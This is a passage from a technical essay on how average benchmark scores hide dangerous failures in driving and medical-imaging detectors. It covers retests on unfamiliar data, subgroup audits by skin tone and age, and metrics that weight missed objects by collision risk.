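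The matching rule is also strict, but a rough box is enough for a car that needs to know something is in its way. With a single IoU threshold of 0.5, RetinaNet found 23.2% of all the objects and 58.1% of those in common classes. Its average recall was 4.1% for small objects and 21.0% for large ones, which are often the nearest.

The home score was also a poor guide to which detector would do best on CODA. The six complete detectors trained on Waymo data ranked in exactly the reverse order on CODA from their order by average precision on Waymo. Cascade Swin was best on Waymo and worst on CODA, and Sparse R-CNN was the other way round. This may have more to do with the number of boxes each detector outputs than with its ability to find objects, because more boxes give it more chances to hit one. When Li and colleagues allowed only ten boxes per picture, all six scored between 3.6% and 5.1%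 and the reversal disappeared. The detectors trained on the other two datasets show no such pattern.

### Detectors that understand words

The designs in that table date from 2021 or earlier, and each can report only the classes on its list. Newer open-vocabulary detectors take a list of words along with the picture and search for the objects those words describe. A vision-language model, which gives written answers to questions about pictures, can write the list.

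*Training-Free Open-Ended Object Detection and Segmentation via Attention as Prompts* (Lin, Wang and Tang, 2024) tested several such systems on CODA. Two open-vocabulary detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, had an average recall of 12.6% and 16.1%, hardly better than RetinaNet. The paper's own system, VL-SAM, reached 40.1% without training on CODA. It prompts a vision-language model to name everything in the scene and uses the model's internal attention to locate each named object. It then passes those locations as points to SAM, a network from Meta that outlines objects.

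VL-SAM's average recall of 40.1% understates how many objects it found, because SAM's outlines do not fit CODA's boxes exactly. Even when Lin and colleagues gave SAM the true boxes, its average recall was only 54.1%. At an IoU of 0.5, VL-SAM found 90.1% of the objects, although about 40% of the objects had a box that fell short of 0.75.

In other respects, the recall figure makes the system look better than it is. Recall does not fall when a system reports objects that aren't there, and Lin and colleagues list hallucination among this system's defects. The figure also comes from running the system repeatedly, on the whole picture and on four sections of it, with ten different questions. Without these repeats, recall was 14.1%. A car has a fraction of a second to react, and Lin and colleagues call the system slow and not ready for practical use.

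Later systems in this line report their results on a different test. *VL-SAM-V2* (2025) shows CODA pictures in which the system picks out sacks and cranes, but its scores are for LVIS, a general image dataset with 1,203 classes. LVIS scores have risen fast. According to *VL-SAM-V3* (2026), Grounding DINO had an average precision of 22.2% on the rare classes and 38.8% on the frequent ones. SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, has 61.9% and 58.8%, so on LVIS it does at least as well on rare classes as on frequent ones.

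That is a big change, but it may not carry over to driving. A class can be rare in LVIS but common on the internet, where such models get much of their training data. The model card in *SAM 3* (2025) recommends extra training for niche domains. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which builds driving simulations of roadworks from dashcam videos, found that the names of rare roadworks objects were the weak point, so it gives SAM 3 examples picked out by a specialised detector. In *SearchAD* (2026), where models search driving images for rare objects, every method had an average precision below 0.1% for cats.

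Suitable training data help a great deal. *Multimodal-Enhanced Objectness Learner for Corner Case Detection in Autonomous Driving* reports an average recall of 76.6% on CODA's validation images for a system trained on 5,100 labelled images. Recognising a stroller without such training is a different task, but the result supports the view that the low scores of 2022 had more to do with the detectors' training than with the limits of cameras.

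Researchers now often use CODA to test written answers. *ECCV 2024 W-CODA* (2025) describes CODA-LM, a set of about 10,000 images for which a model has to describe the scene, explain why an object matters and suggest what the driver should do. In *Towards Safe Mobility* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen3-VL gave the best driving suggestions of the baseline models. These scores cannot be converted into recall, because a written suggestion does not mark an object's position with a box. The images have also changed since the original release, and the project's website, CODA (2021), now lists about 10,000 scenes and 43 categories.

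Some detectors can now find unfamiliar objects, but it is still unclear whether a detector fast enough for a car can do so without producing a large number of false boxes.

### New places, and new sensors

A CODA score reflects unfamiliar streets as well as unfamiliar objects, because BDD100K and Waymo were recorded in the United States and the CODA scenes come from China, Germany and Singapore.

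Xia, Li and colleagues, in *OpenAD*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, separate the two. They took 2,000 scenes from five driving datasets and labelled 6,597 rare objects in them, in addition to 13,164 common objects that already had labels. For every object they noted whether its class occurs in the training data of each dataset. They then tested detectors trained only on nuScenes and calculated recall separately for nuScenes scenes and for scenes from the other four datasets. These are the results for classes that the detectors knew:

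| Detector | Output | Sensors | Recall, nuScenes scenes | Recall, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseBEV | 3D | cameras | 61.4% | 7.1% |
| BEVFusion | 3D | cameras and lidar | 59.9% | 20.6% |
| BEVFormer v2 | 3D | cameras | 56.6% | 27.2% |
| TransFusion-L | 3D | lidar | 52.2% | 24.0% |
| CenterPoint | 3D | lidar | 44.2% | 11.4% |
| Co-DETR | 2D | camera | 45.4% | 26.1% |
| Mask R-CNN | 2D | camera | 27.8% | 23.4% |

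The 3D detectors must place an object within a few metres of its true position, while the 2D detectors only have to draw a box in the image, so the two groups' recall levels are not comparable. The important figure is the loss within each row. SparseBEV has the highest recall on its home benchmark but loses almost nine tenths of it on the other datasets. BEVFormer v2 is about five points behind SparseBEV on the home benchmark but finds nearly four times as many objects on the other datasets. The preprint *OpenAD* (2024) concludes that some models improve on their home benchmark at the expense of their abilities in the wider world, and that home tests alone cannot reveal which ones.

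The datasets behind the last column differ in where the cameras sit, what lenses they have and how the lidar scans, as well as in city, so the drops can't be attributed to the new city alone. A 3D detector that uses only cameras has to infer distance from how large an object appears and how high it stands in the picture, and a rule learned on one car can be badly off on another. Mask R-CNN, which needs no distances, loses only four points. Co-DETR, a stronger 2D detector, loses 19, so the change of sensors probably doesn't explain all of the drops. A company that drives the same car in a new city should expect a smaller drop than SparseBEV's, but this experiment doesn't show how much smaller. The table also averages over classes, so it doesn't show whether the results are better or worse for pedestrians than for cars.

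Every detector in the table scored between zero and 0.1% on classes outside the nuScenes training data, almost entirely because of the matching rule. In this part of the test, a box counts only if its class name is very close in meaning to the label, and a detector with ten class names cannot produce "manhole cover". It may have reported the object under a wrong name, which would have counted in CODA. The scores are therefore not evidence that a car would drive into the object.

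Open-vocabulary detectors behave differently. Find n' Propagate, which uses lidar, finds only 18.5% of the known objects in nuScenes scenes but 23.4% in the others, and about 7% to 11% of the unknown objects. Xia and colleagues also merged the outputs of BEVFusion and their own open-world detector. The combination found 64.8% of the known objects in nuScenes scenes but only 39.1% in the others, though that was almost double what BEVFusion found alone.

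### Rain, fog and a person on the ground

Collecting and labelling real footage of fog is slow, so many weather tests use a simulator. Gong, Zhang and colleagues, in *SDAC* (2024), generated scenes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained detectors on 1,861 scenes in clear sunshine and tested them on 796 other clear scenes and 396 scenes with rain or fog.

The camera detectors' scores fell by more than a third. Faster R-CNN dropped from an mAP of 59.5% to 35.6%, CenterNet from 47.0% to 29.3% and Deformable DETR from 52.6% to 33.0%. The lidar detectors' scores hardly changed, with PV-RCNN going from 92.1% to 92.0% and PointRCNN from 81.8% to 81.6%. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that 3D detectors are more robust to weather.

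The lidar result probably reflects the simulator more than lidar itself. Real fog scatters laser pulses, weakens the echoes from distant objects and can create false echoes nearby. The paper gives the simulated lidar's range and scan rate but mentions no effect of fog on its pulses. One would expect a drop as small as 0.1 points if the simulated weather changed the camera images but not the laser pulses.

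Simulated fog is a reasonable substitute for real fog only in how it reduces contrast with distance in camera images. A detector that loses 24 points in simulated fog has a weakness worth testing in real fog, but the loss there could be different. The size of the loss depends partly on how thick the simulated fog is. A simulator may also leave out drops on the lens, spray from a truck, or headlights reflected in a wet road, and it won't show people hunching under umbrellas unless somebody models that.

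Part of the drop may also come from different traffic, because 796 clear scenes and 396 rainy or foggy ones cannot all be matched street for street. A corruption benchmark avoids this problem by adding artificial fog, snow or noise to labelled recordings, so each altered recording can be compared with its original. The same method can imitate sensor faults, such as a dead camera or missing laser beams. It isolates the effect of the damage, but how realistic the damage is depends on the formula used to produce it.

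Accident scenes produced worse results than bad weather in this experiment. Gong and colleagues built 297 of them, with an overturned vehicle and a person lying on the road directly in front of the car. A person lying on the road is well within the ODD of any city car, but the three camera detectors had an average precision of 0.2% to 0.3% for people. Some of these scenes were rainy or foggy, but the weather cannot be the main reason, because the same detectors scored 29% to 35% for cars in them. In the training pictures, people were always standing. Adding flipped and rotated pictures to the training data raised Faster R-CNN to 21.7% for people, but the other two detectors reached only 7.2% and 6.1%.

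### Trucks full of trees

*M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of a detector that scores well on average but fails on a rare object. The paper presents a generative model that produces artificial driving videos with matching lidar scans. The team wanted to know whether such videos could teach a detector about objects that rarely appear in recordings, and chose trucks hauling large trees. Branches hide nearly the entire truck from behind, and hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings contained fewer than five clips of such a truck.

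Cheng and colleagues adapted their video model to the handful of real clips and used it to generate 500 ten-second clips of tree trucks in varied settings. They trained one detector on 50,000 real clips and another on the same clips plus the 500 generated ones. They tested both on 99 labelled boxes of tree trucks and on a regular test set.

| Training data | Tree trucks found | mAP on the regular test set |
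|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1 of 99 (1.0%) | 66.7% |
| The same, plus 500 artificial clips | 69 of 99 (69.7%) | 66.8% |

The first row is a retest of a single detector, which has a respectable mAP but misses nearly all tree trucks. The second row is a separately trained detector. Its recall on tree trucks is 68.7 percentage points higher, but its mAP is only 0.1 higher, a difference that could easily be chance. mAP therefore gives almost no sign of the large difference in recall, and would not have helped anyone choose between the two detectors.

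The 69.7% is an uncertain estimate of how well the repair works. If the 99 boxes were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 60% to 78%. But the paper does not explain where the boxes came from. If they came from five clips of about 20 boxes each, with a correlation of 0.9 within a clip, they would provide only as much information as five or six independent examples, and the interval would widen to roughly 30% to 90%. If they came from the same clips that were used to teach the video model what a tree truck looks like, the second detector was also indirectly exposed to the test data. The paper doesn't report the number of false tree truck detections either, although the steady mAP makes a large number unlikely. The first detector's result is still poor despite these uncertainties, because it found only one of the 99 boxes.

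### From a failed retest to a failure rate

A failed retest proves that the first score did not carry over to the new data, but it cannot show how often the failure will happen in use, because the people who built most of these test sets deliberately looked for difficult cases.

CODA comes closest to offering a frequency, since it contains about one in every thousand ONCE scenes. Multiplying that by RetinaNet's miss rate of 87% would still not give a failure rate, because several scenes may show the same row of cones and the shortlist program overlooked many objects. Li and colleagues tested the program on KITTI scenes, which had been selected without it. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, it found 45% of the large objects and 24% of the medium-sized ones. The true share of scenes with such objects is therefore probably higher than one in a thousand, by an unknown factor.

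For tree trucks, fewer than five clips in at least 100,000 hours would mean at most one encounter per 25,000 hours of driving. At that rate, a fleet of 2,500 cars driving ten hours a day might meet one daily, though a single car would go years without meeting one. This estimate assumes that the search found every tree truck in the recordings. If Cheng and colleagues searched with a detector like their first one, which recognises one in 99, they would have missed most of them.

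## Audits that split an existing test set into subgroups

A subgroup audit adds labels to the existing test images, whereas a retest needs new images. Someone labels an extra property of each example, such as whether a pedestrian is a child, and then scores the same model on each group separately. This is cheap because it requires no new recordings or retraining. However, the group must already be in the images. Auditing the regular test set in the M4World experiment would have exposed the weakness on tree trucks only if that set contained some.

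### The chest drain

The best-known case from medicine involves pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. If an X-ray shows both a collapsed lung and a drain, doctors have already diagnosed the patient and started treatment.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports an audit of a network trained on CXR14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team labelled the test images for drains and scored the network separately on images with and without them.

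The metric was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with a collapsed lung a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network had probably learned to treat the drain as a sign of a collapsed lung, since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one.

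An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* describes how such a network could move urgent X-rays to the front of the queue when a radiologist might not look at them for some time, such as overnight. The patients who would benefit have no drain yet, so the relevant score is 0.77.

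The exact size of the gap between the two groups is less certain. If both had been compared with the same negative X-rays, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of their AUCs, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, but it was 0.87. The negative X-rays probably differed, which could account for part of the gap.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem "hidden stratification", where a class such as "pneumothorax" contains unlabelled subsets and the model does much worse on some of them. They also found it in hip fractures, where one network detected 98.1% of 643 fractures but only about 90% of the 38 subtle ones. With so few subtle fractures, the 95% interval for their detection rate runs from roughly 77% to 96%, so the true shortfall could be anywhere from about two to twenty percentage points.

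Label errors can also lower a subgroup's score. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, a network that classified images as normal or abnormal had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The dataset's original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so some of the network's answers counted as errors may have been correct. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add that the gap in AUC is unlikely to matter to patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent.

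Not every pneumothorax detector has the drain problem. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial system on 2,557 chest X-ray studies labelled by three specialists. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for the more dangerous tension type. No subgroup, including patients with drains, had an AUC more than 0.05 below that of the whole set, which was the study's threshold for clinical significance. The system's maker publishes the result on its website, which is a reason for some caution, though it is some reassurance that Oakden-Rayner is a co-author.

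### Skin cancer on light and dark skin

No public test set contained biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin, so for *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) had to collect new images instead of relabeling existing ones. They gathered 656 photographs of biopsy-identified lesions from Stanford clinics: 208 on light skin, 241 on medium and 207 on dark. For each lesion on dark skin, they looked for one on light skin with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age, so that a difference in diseases would not be mistaken for an effect of skin tone.

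They tested three models that classify lesions as benign or malignant. The team's earlier workshop paper, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), gives 95% intervals and separate results for common diseases:

| Model | AUC on its original test data | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin | Common diseases, light | Common diseases, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 (0.55–0.73) | 0.55 (0.46–0.64) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
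| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 (0.50–0.71) | 0.50 (0.41–0.58) | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 (0.63–0.79) | 0.57 (0.48–0.67) | 0.75 | 0.63 |

ModelDerm, DeepDerm and HAM 10000 all did worse on dark skin, and DeepDerm did no better than guessing. The groups are small, though. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals gives each light-dark difference a margin of error of about 0.13, and only HAM 10000's difference, 0.15, is larger than that. ModelDerm, the only one of the three trained on both white and Asian patients, had no gap between light and dark skin for common diseases.

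The gap is much clearer at the operating point, where the model's output becomes a yes-or-no answer. ModelDerm detected 41% of the 49 cancers on light skin and 12% of the 48 on dark skin. DeepDerm detected 69% and 23%. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. HAM 10000 detected hardly any cancers in either group, because a threshold chosen on its original data did not suit the new photographs. Similar scores across groups can therefore mean that a model performs equally badly on all of them.

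Skin tone explains only part of the drop from the original scores. Even on light skin, no model had an AUC above 0.72. The new set contained uncommon diseases, as well as lesions ambiguous enough for a doctor to order a biopsy, and the HAM 10000 model had been trained only on close-ups taken through a dermatoscope (a skin microscope).

When the team trained DeepDerm and HAM 10000 further on the new photographs, the gap disappeared (0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark for DeepDerm). This suggests that the training data caused the gap and that dark skin is not inherently harder for a network to classify. Three dermatologists judging the same photographs also did worse on dark skin, recognising 59% of the cancers compared with 72% on light skin. Many datasets take their labels from such judgements. If a dermatologist and a model miss the same cancer, the model's answer counts as correct, so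 an audit using those labels would understate the gap.

Later results are mixed. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, reports an average AUC difference of 0.07 in favour of lighter skin. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a review, describes a 2025 test of ChatGPT-4o on 324 biopsy-confirmed images, in which the model was significantly less sensitive to melanoma on darker skin.

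In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested four other networks on the Stanford photographs. They report gaps between skin tones of 0.10 to 0.18 in balanced accuracy (the average of the share of malignant lesions and the share of benign lesions classified correctly). The direction of the gaps varied, with one network doing worst on the lightest skin and another on the darkest.

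Those gaps may be mostly noise. Each is the difference between the best and worst of three groups, so it can never be negative, and each group had only 55 to 77 test images. If a network classified two thirds of lesions correctly on every skin tone, and each group had 65 images, a quarter of them malignant, the best and worst groups would still differ by about 0.11 on average. Kunwor and colleagues acknowledge that the groups are too small for strong claims about direction. They found a much larger drop, from 0.62 to 0.21, when a network trained on skin cancers had to classify mostly other skin conditions, although the two scores come from different classification tasks.

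### Pedestrians by age and skin tone

In *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) audited eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images from existing driving datasets. Two people independently labelled each clearly visible pedestrian as adult or child and as male or female, and a third settled their disagreements. Skin-tone labels already existed for one dataset, BDD100K. The labels covered 19,524 adults and 591 children, 8,805 males and 7,265 females, and 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned pedestrians.

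The eight detectors missed children more often than adults, by an average of 20 percentage points. Faster R-CNN, the best of them at finding children, missed 26% of children and about 5% of adults. With 591 children, the margin of error on that 26% is about 3.5 points, so chance cannot explain the gap. The gap hardly changed when the team discarded up to four fifths of the adults to make the groups closer in size.

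Children may be harder to detect only because they are smaller. Li, Sarro and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes. That finding doesn't separate the effect of age from that of size, but comparing children with adults whose boxes are equally tall would. A child in front of the car is in the same danger whatever the cause, but the cause affects the choice of repair. If it is size, a higher-resolution camera might help and more pictures of children might not.

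Males and females had almost equal miss rates overall, with a gap of 1.2 points. The result for skin tone changed completely between versions of the paper. The first, titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.5 points more often. The revised gap is 0.4 points, and it is light-skinned pedestrians whom the detectors miss slightly more often. Adding up the revised results, which the paper gives by image contrast, shows where the change came from:

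| Detector | Light-skinned missed, first version | Dark-skinned missed, first version | Light-skinned missed, revised | Dark-skinned missed, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 8.1% | 38.8% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| RetinaNet | 10.8% | 38.8% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.7% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.4% | 3.7% | 5.2% | 3.0% |

The group sizes are the same in both versions, and so are the rates for the other four detectors, which specialise in pedestrians. The people and their labels had therefore not changed, and the original gap must have come from how the team ran or scored YOLOX and RetinaNet. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), an older audit that also used BDD100K, did find poorer detection of pedestrians with darker skin. The revised figures are strong evidence for an age gap but weak evidence for a general skin-tone gap in these eight detectors.

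### Small groups and many comparisons

Dividing small groups further makes their miss rates less certain, as the same audit shows. The detectors' miss rate was about 22 percentage points higher for children than for adults by day, and about 25 points higher at night. But the night images contained only about 70 children, so one detector's miss rate for them has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is too large to establish that the gap widens in the dark.

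The rain subset had even fewer children, probably 20, since their miss rates are all multiples of 5%. The average age gap was almost the same in rain (21.6 points) as in dry weather (21.3), but three of the four specialised detectors no longer had a statistically significant gap in rain. Li, Sarro and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce the bias. However, significance was lost because 20 children are too few to confirm a gap of that size reliably.

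Subgroups with very few positive cases can give absurd results. In *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment*, experienced doctors looking for a pneumothorax had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on good-quality X-rays and 0.99 on poor-quality ones. Poor image quality presumably does not make doctors more accurate, and the paper warns that few positive cases remained after the split.

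Splitting the data in many ways also makes it more likely that some differences will look significant by chance. The usual threshold for statistical significance carries a one-in-twenty risk of this, and Li, Sarro and colleagues apply it to each comparison separately. They compare three pairs of groups for eight detectors, overall, by day, at night, at three levels of contrast, in rain and in dry weather. That makes 192 comparisons, so about ten would be significant even if every detector worked equally well for everyone.

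The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.00026. The overall age gap easily passes this stricter threshold. At medium contrast, four detectors missed light-skinned pedestrians more often than dark-skinned ones, but these differences are significant only at 0.05, not at 0.00026.

A strict threshold can also hide a real weakness in a small group, which is a bad tradeoff when the weakness could kill someone. A sensible compromise is to treat an uncorrected finding as tentative and check it on new images. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, recommends naming the subgroups in advance and reporting an interval for each.

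### Properties without a label

Auditors can split a test set only by properties that someone has recorded. Some properties come with the image file. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) could compare three hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* because they knew where each X-ray came from. Other properties depend on human judgement. Li, Sarro and colleagues left out disability because annotators cannot identify it consistently in pictures of pedestrians, so their audit has no miss rate for wheelchair users. They also labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, which excludes many distant or half-hidden children.

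Even a recorded label may measure the wrong attribute. Daneshjou and colleagues sorted their patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which describes how skin reacts to sunlight. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that the scale was not designed as a general scale of skin tone.

Subgroups shrink quickly as more labels are added. Ten yes-or-no properties produce 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 pedestrians would average fewer than ten per combination. But the combinations can matter. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* points out that a low score for one property may result from several acting together, such as location, contrast and occlusion.

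### Searching for weak groups automatically

Automatic slice discovery tries to find groups of images, called slices, on which a model performs poorly, without needing labels for those groups. A neural network first converts each test image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The program then looks for clusters of similar images on which the model makes unusually many errors, and a person tries to name what the images in each cluster have in common. *Domino* (2022), one such method, requires that a slice capture a concept an expert would recognise and that the model perform worse on it by a chosen margin.

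An audit of a detector groups individual objects instead of whole images. *VISLIX* (2025) computes an embedding for every hit, miss and false detection from the object and its surroundings. It searches for dense clusters of errors, adds the nearby hits, and calculates precision and recall for each cluster.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested whether a simple form of clustering could find subgroups they already knew about. It worked well on the images of collapsed lungs, where 17% of the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% of the low-error cluster. A person comparing the clusters would probably have noticed the drains. Clustering didn't help with the bone X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, a difference too small to reveal the subgroup.

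Clusters that look convincing can also mislead. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) had people form hypotheses from the output of two discovery methods and then checked those hypotheses. According to *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), models that did badly on a discovered slice often did not do badly on the full set of images that fit its description. Suppose a program presents 20 pedestrians that a detector missed, and many of them carry umbrellas. The program picked these 20 partly because the detector missed them. If the test set has 400 people with umbrellas and the detector finds 390, umbrellas are not the problem. Testing the hypothesis requires all the images of people with umbrellas, and *What Is Wrong with My Model?* presents a tool for collecting every image that fits a description.

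Some weaknesses may not form a cluster. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a machine took the picture. If the embedding has discarded that information, images from a faulty scanner will be scattered among the others even when the fault causes the errors. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) therefore also uses information from outside the image, such as written reports and patient records. This can help in hospitals, where radiologists usually write a report on each X-ray, but street images rarely come with one.

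## How average scores hide dangerous misses, and metrics that weight errors by danger

Suppose engineers test two detectors on the same 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 are near the car and 900 are far away.

| Detector | Near pedestrians found | Far pedestrians found | Recall | Near pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 of 100 | 801 of 900 | 90.0% | 1 |
| B | 90 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 94.5% | 10 |

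B's recall is 4.5 percentage points higher than A's, but B misses ten people close to the car and A misses one. Far pedestrians make up 90% of the test set, so finding an extra 1% of them raises recall nine times as much as finding an extra 1% of the near ones. This mixture is plausible, since a street usually has more people in the distance than just in front of the car.

Which detector is safer depends on how much worse it is to miss a near pedestrian than a far one. If missing a near pedestrian counts as much as missing w far ones, A's errors add up to w + 99 and B's to 10w + 45. The totals are equal when w is 6, so A is safer if missing a near pedestrian is more than six times as bad. Ordinary recall sets w to 1, and so does mean average precision (mAP), because it is computed using the same recall.

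### Misses that do no harm

Weighting all errors equally can also make a system look less safe than it is. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car driving at 30 km/h whose emergency-braking network fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The car would take a minute to reach the pedestrian, and it can stop in about 15 metres. They point out that counting this miss gives the network a worse safety rating than it deserves.

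A metric that ignores harmless errors can be higher or lower than recall. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), which Volk and colleagues first presented in 2020, defines zones around the car in which a collision is possible and penalises missed objects in them. In one of its tests, recall was 0.35 and the safety score was 0.58, while in another they were 0.50 and 0.47. Recall and the safety score use different scales, so their values aren't directly comparable, but ranking the two tests by recall gives the opposite order to ranking them by safety score.

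### The nuScenes detection score

The best-known driving-specific alternative to mAP comes from the makers of the nuScenes dataset. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues defined the nuScenes detection score (NDS) in *nuScenes* (2019):

NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The sum covers five errors: position in metres, size, heading in radians, velocity in metres per second, and attributes such as whether a person is sitting or standing. They are computed only for objects that the detector has found. Half of the score thus depends on finding objects and half on describing them well.

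A car that has to predict where objects will be in two seconds needs accurate descriptions of them, including their velocity. PointPillars, a lidar detector, and MonoDIS, which uses cameras, had almost the same mAP (30.5% and 30.4%), but PointPillars had an NDS of 45.3% and MonoDIS only 38.4%. Most of the gap comes from velocity. PointPillars had an average velocity error of 0.32 m/s, which adds 6.8 points to its NDS. MonoDIS had an average error of 1.55 m/s, which adds none, because the formula caps each error at 1 and would score an error of 15 m/s the same way.

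PointPillars has a higher NDS than MonoDIS but is much worse at detecting bicycles. Its average precision was 59.7% for pedestrians and 1.1% for bicycles, compared with 37.0% and 24.5% for MonoDIS. NDS alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing between them when cyclists' safety matters.

The score also doesn't depend on where an object is relative to the car's path. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, took the true objects in each scene and deleted five vehicles, chosen by distance in one experiment and by speed in another. NDS stayed about the same regardless of the missing vehicles' distance or speed.

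### Weights for distance, time and injury

Distance is the simplest stand-in for danger. In *From Evaluation to Verification* (2021), Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues tested a network that labels each pixel of an image, using 1,196 simulated pedestrians 2 to 120 metres away. The overlap between predicted and true pedestrian pixels (IoU) fell roughly linearly with distance, so the overall average was a poor measure of performance on either near or far pedestrians.

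Instead of averaging, they suggest requiring the network to find every pedestrian within a chosen distance, while allowing it to miss some who are farther away. They found a detection threshold at which the network did this on their test images. This criterion matches a safety requirement much better than a mean does, but the result is weak evidence that the network meets such a requirement, because they chose the threshold on the same images they used to report success, and the scenes were all in daylight on one simulated map. Even if all 1,196 pedestrians had been nearby and independent, a perfect result would only show that the miss rate is below about 0.25%.

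Distance alone also treats a person 10 metres behind the car like one 10 metres ahead. Time-to-collision (TTC), in its simplest form the distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, does not. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, turn it into a weight between 0 and 1:

criticality = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

An object one second from a collision gets a criticality weight of 0.99, one at 2.5 seconds gets 0.5, and one at four seconds gets 0.01. The metric adds rules for close passes, for vehicles approaching from behind and for pedestrians, who can change direction suddenly. It then multiplies criticality by the severity of the likely injury, estimated from crash statistics. To keep many good detections from masking one deadly miss, the final average counts the worst object 16 times, the second worst four times and all others once.

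In one scene from Gamerdinger and colleagues, a car approaches a junction and its detector misses a vehicle coming from the left that will hit it. Over 28 frames, the object safety score drops from 0.74 to 0.04. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds nearly everything else. Across 159 simulated accident scenarios, mean recall was 0.95, while the object safety score averaged 0.70 and fell as low as 0.02. The researchers produced these detections with a statistical model of a sensor instead of a trained network, so the results show that the metric responds to the errors it was designed for, but not how often real detectors make them.

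### Counting the braking

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, avoid an abstract weight and calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For a stationary object at distance d, a car with speed v and reaction time t needs a deceleration of

a = v² / (2 × (d − v × t))

A missed object's score is the highest deceleration the car would need to stop before reaching it, taken over the time the detector fails to detect it. At 50 km/h, with an assumed reaction time of 0.3 seconds, stopping for an object 60 metres ahead requires 1.7 m/s², which passengers would find comfortable. At 20 metres it requires 6.1 m/s², which is emergency braking.

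Phantom objects get a different score, which is the average unnecessary braking multiplied by how long the phantom lasts. One phantom stayed in front of a car for 19 seconds. It would not have caused hard braking in any single frame, but in total it would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

Accounting for how long phantom cars last reverses the ranking of two systems tested on nuScenes. The detector CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than the pipeline AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but AB3DMOT's lasted longer and required more braking in total (60,242 m/s against 39,955 m/s). BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, produced the fewest phantom cars (3,440) but missed the most real ones, and more of its misses counted as critical (919, against 696 for AB3DMOT). These comparisons are provisional because Kaul and colleagues used the same confidence threshold for all three,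 although the detectors' confidence values mean different things. With other thresholds, BEVFusion might have missed fewer cars but produced more phantoms.

Depending on the detector, dataset and type of error, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for being critical. The remainder still overstates the danger, because the calculation first checks whether two vehicles could collide, given limits on how fast they can accelerate and swerve, but does not account for lanes or kerbs. About 90% of the "critical" missed cars on nuScenes were off the car's path, often by more than 20 metres. A stricter collision check kept only 2% of all missed objects, but it may discard some that could have become dangerous if somebody had swerved. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the metrics to find errors worth a closer look, not to certify safety.

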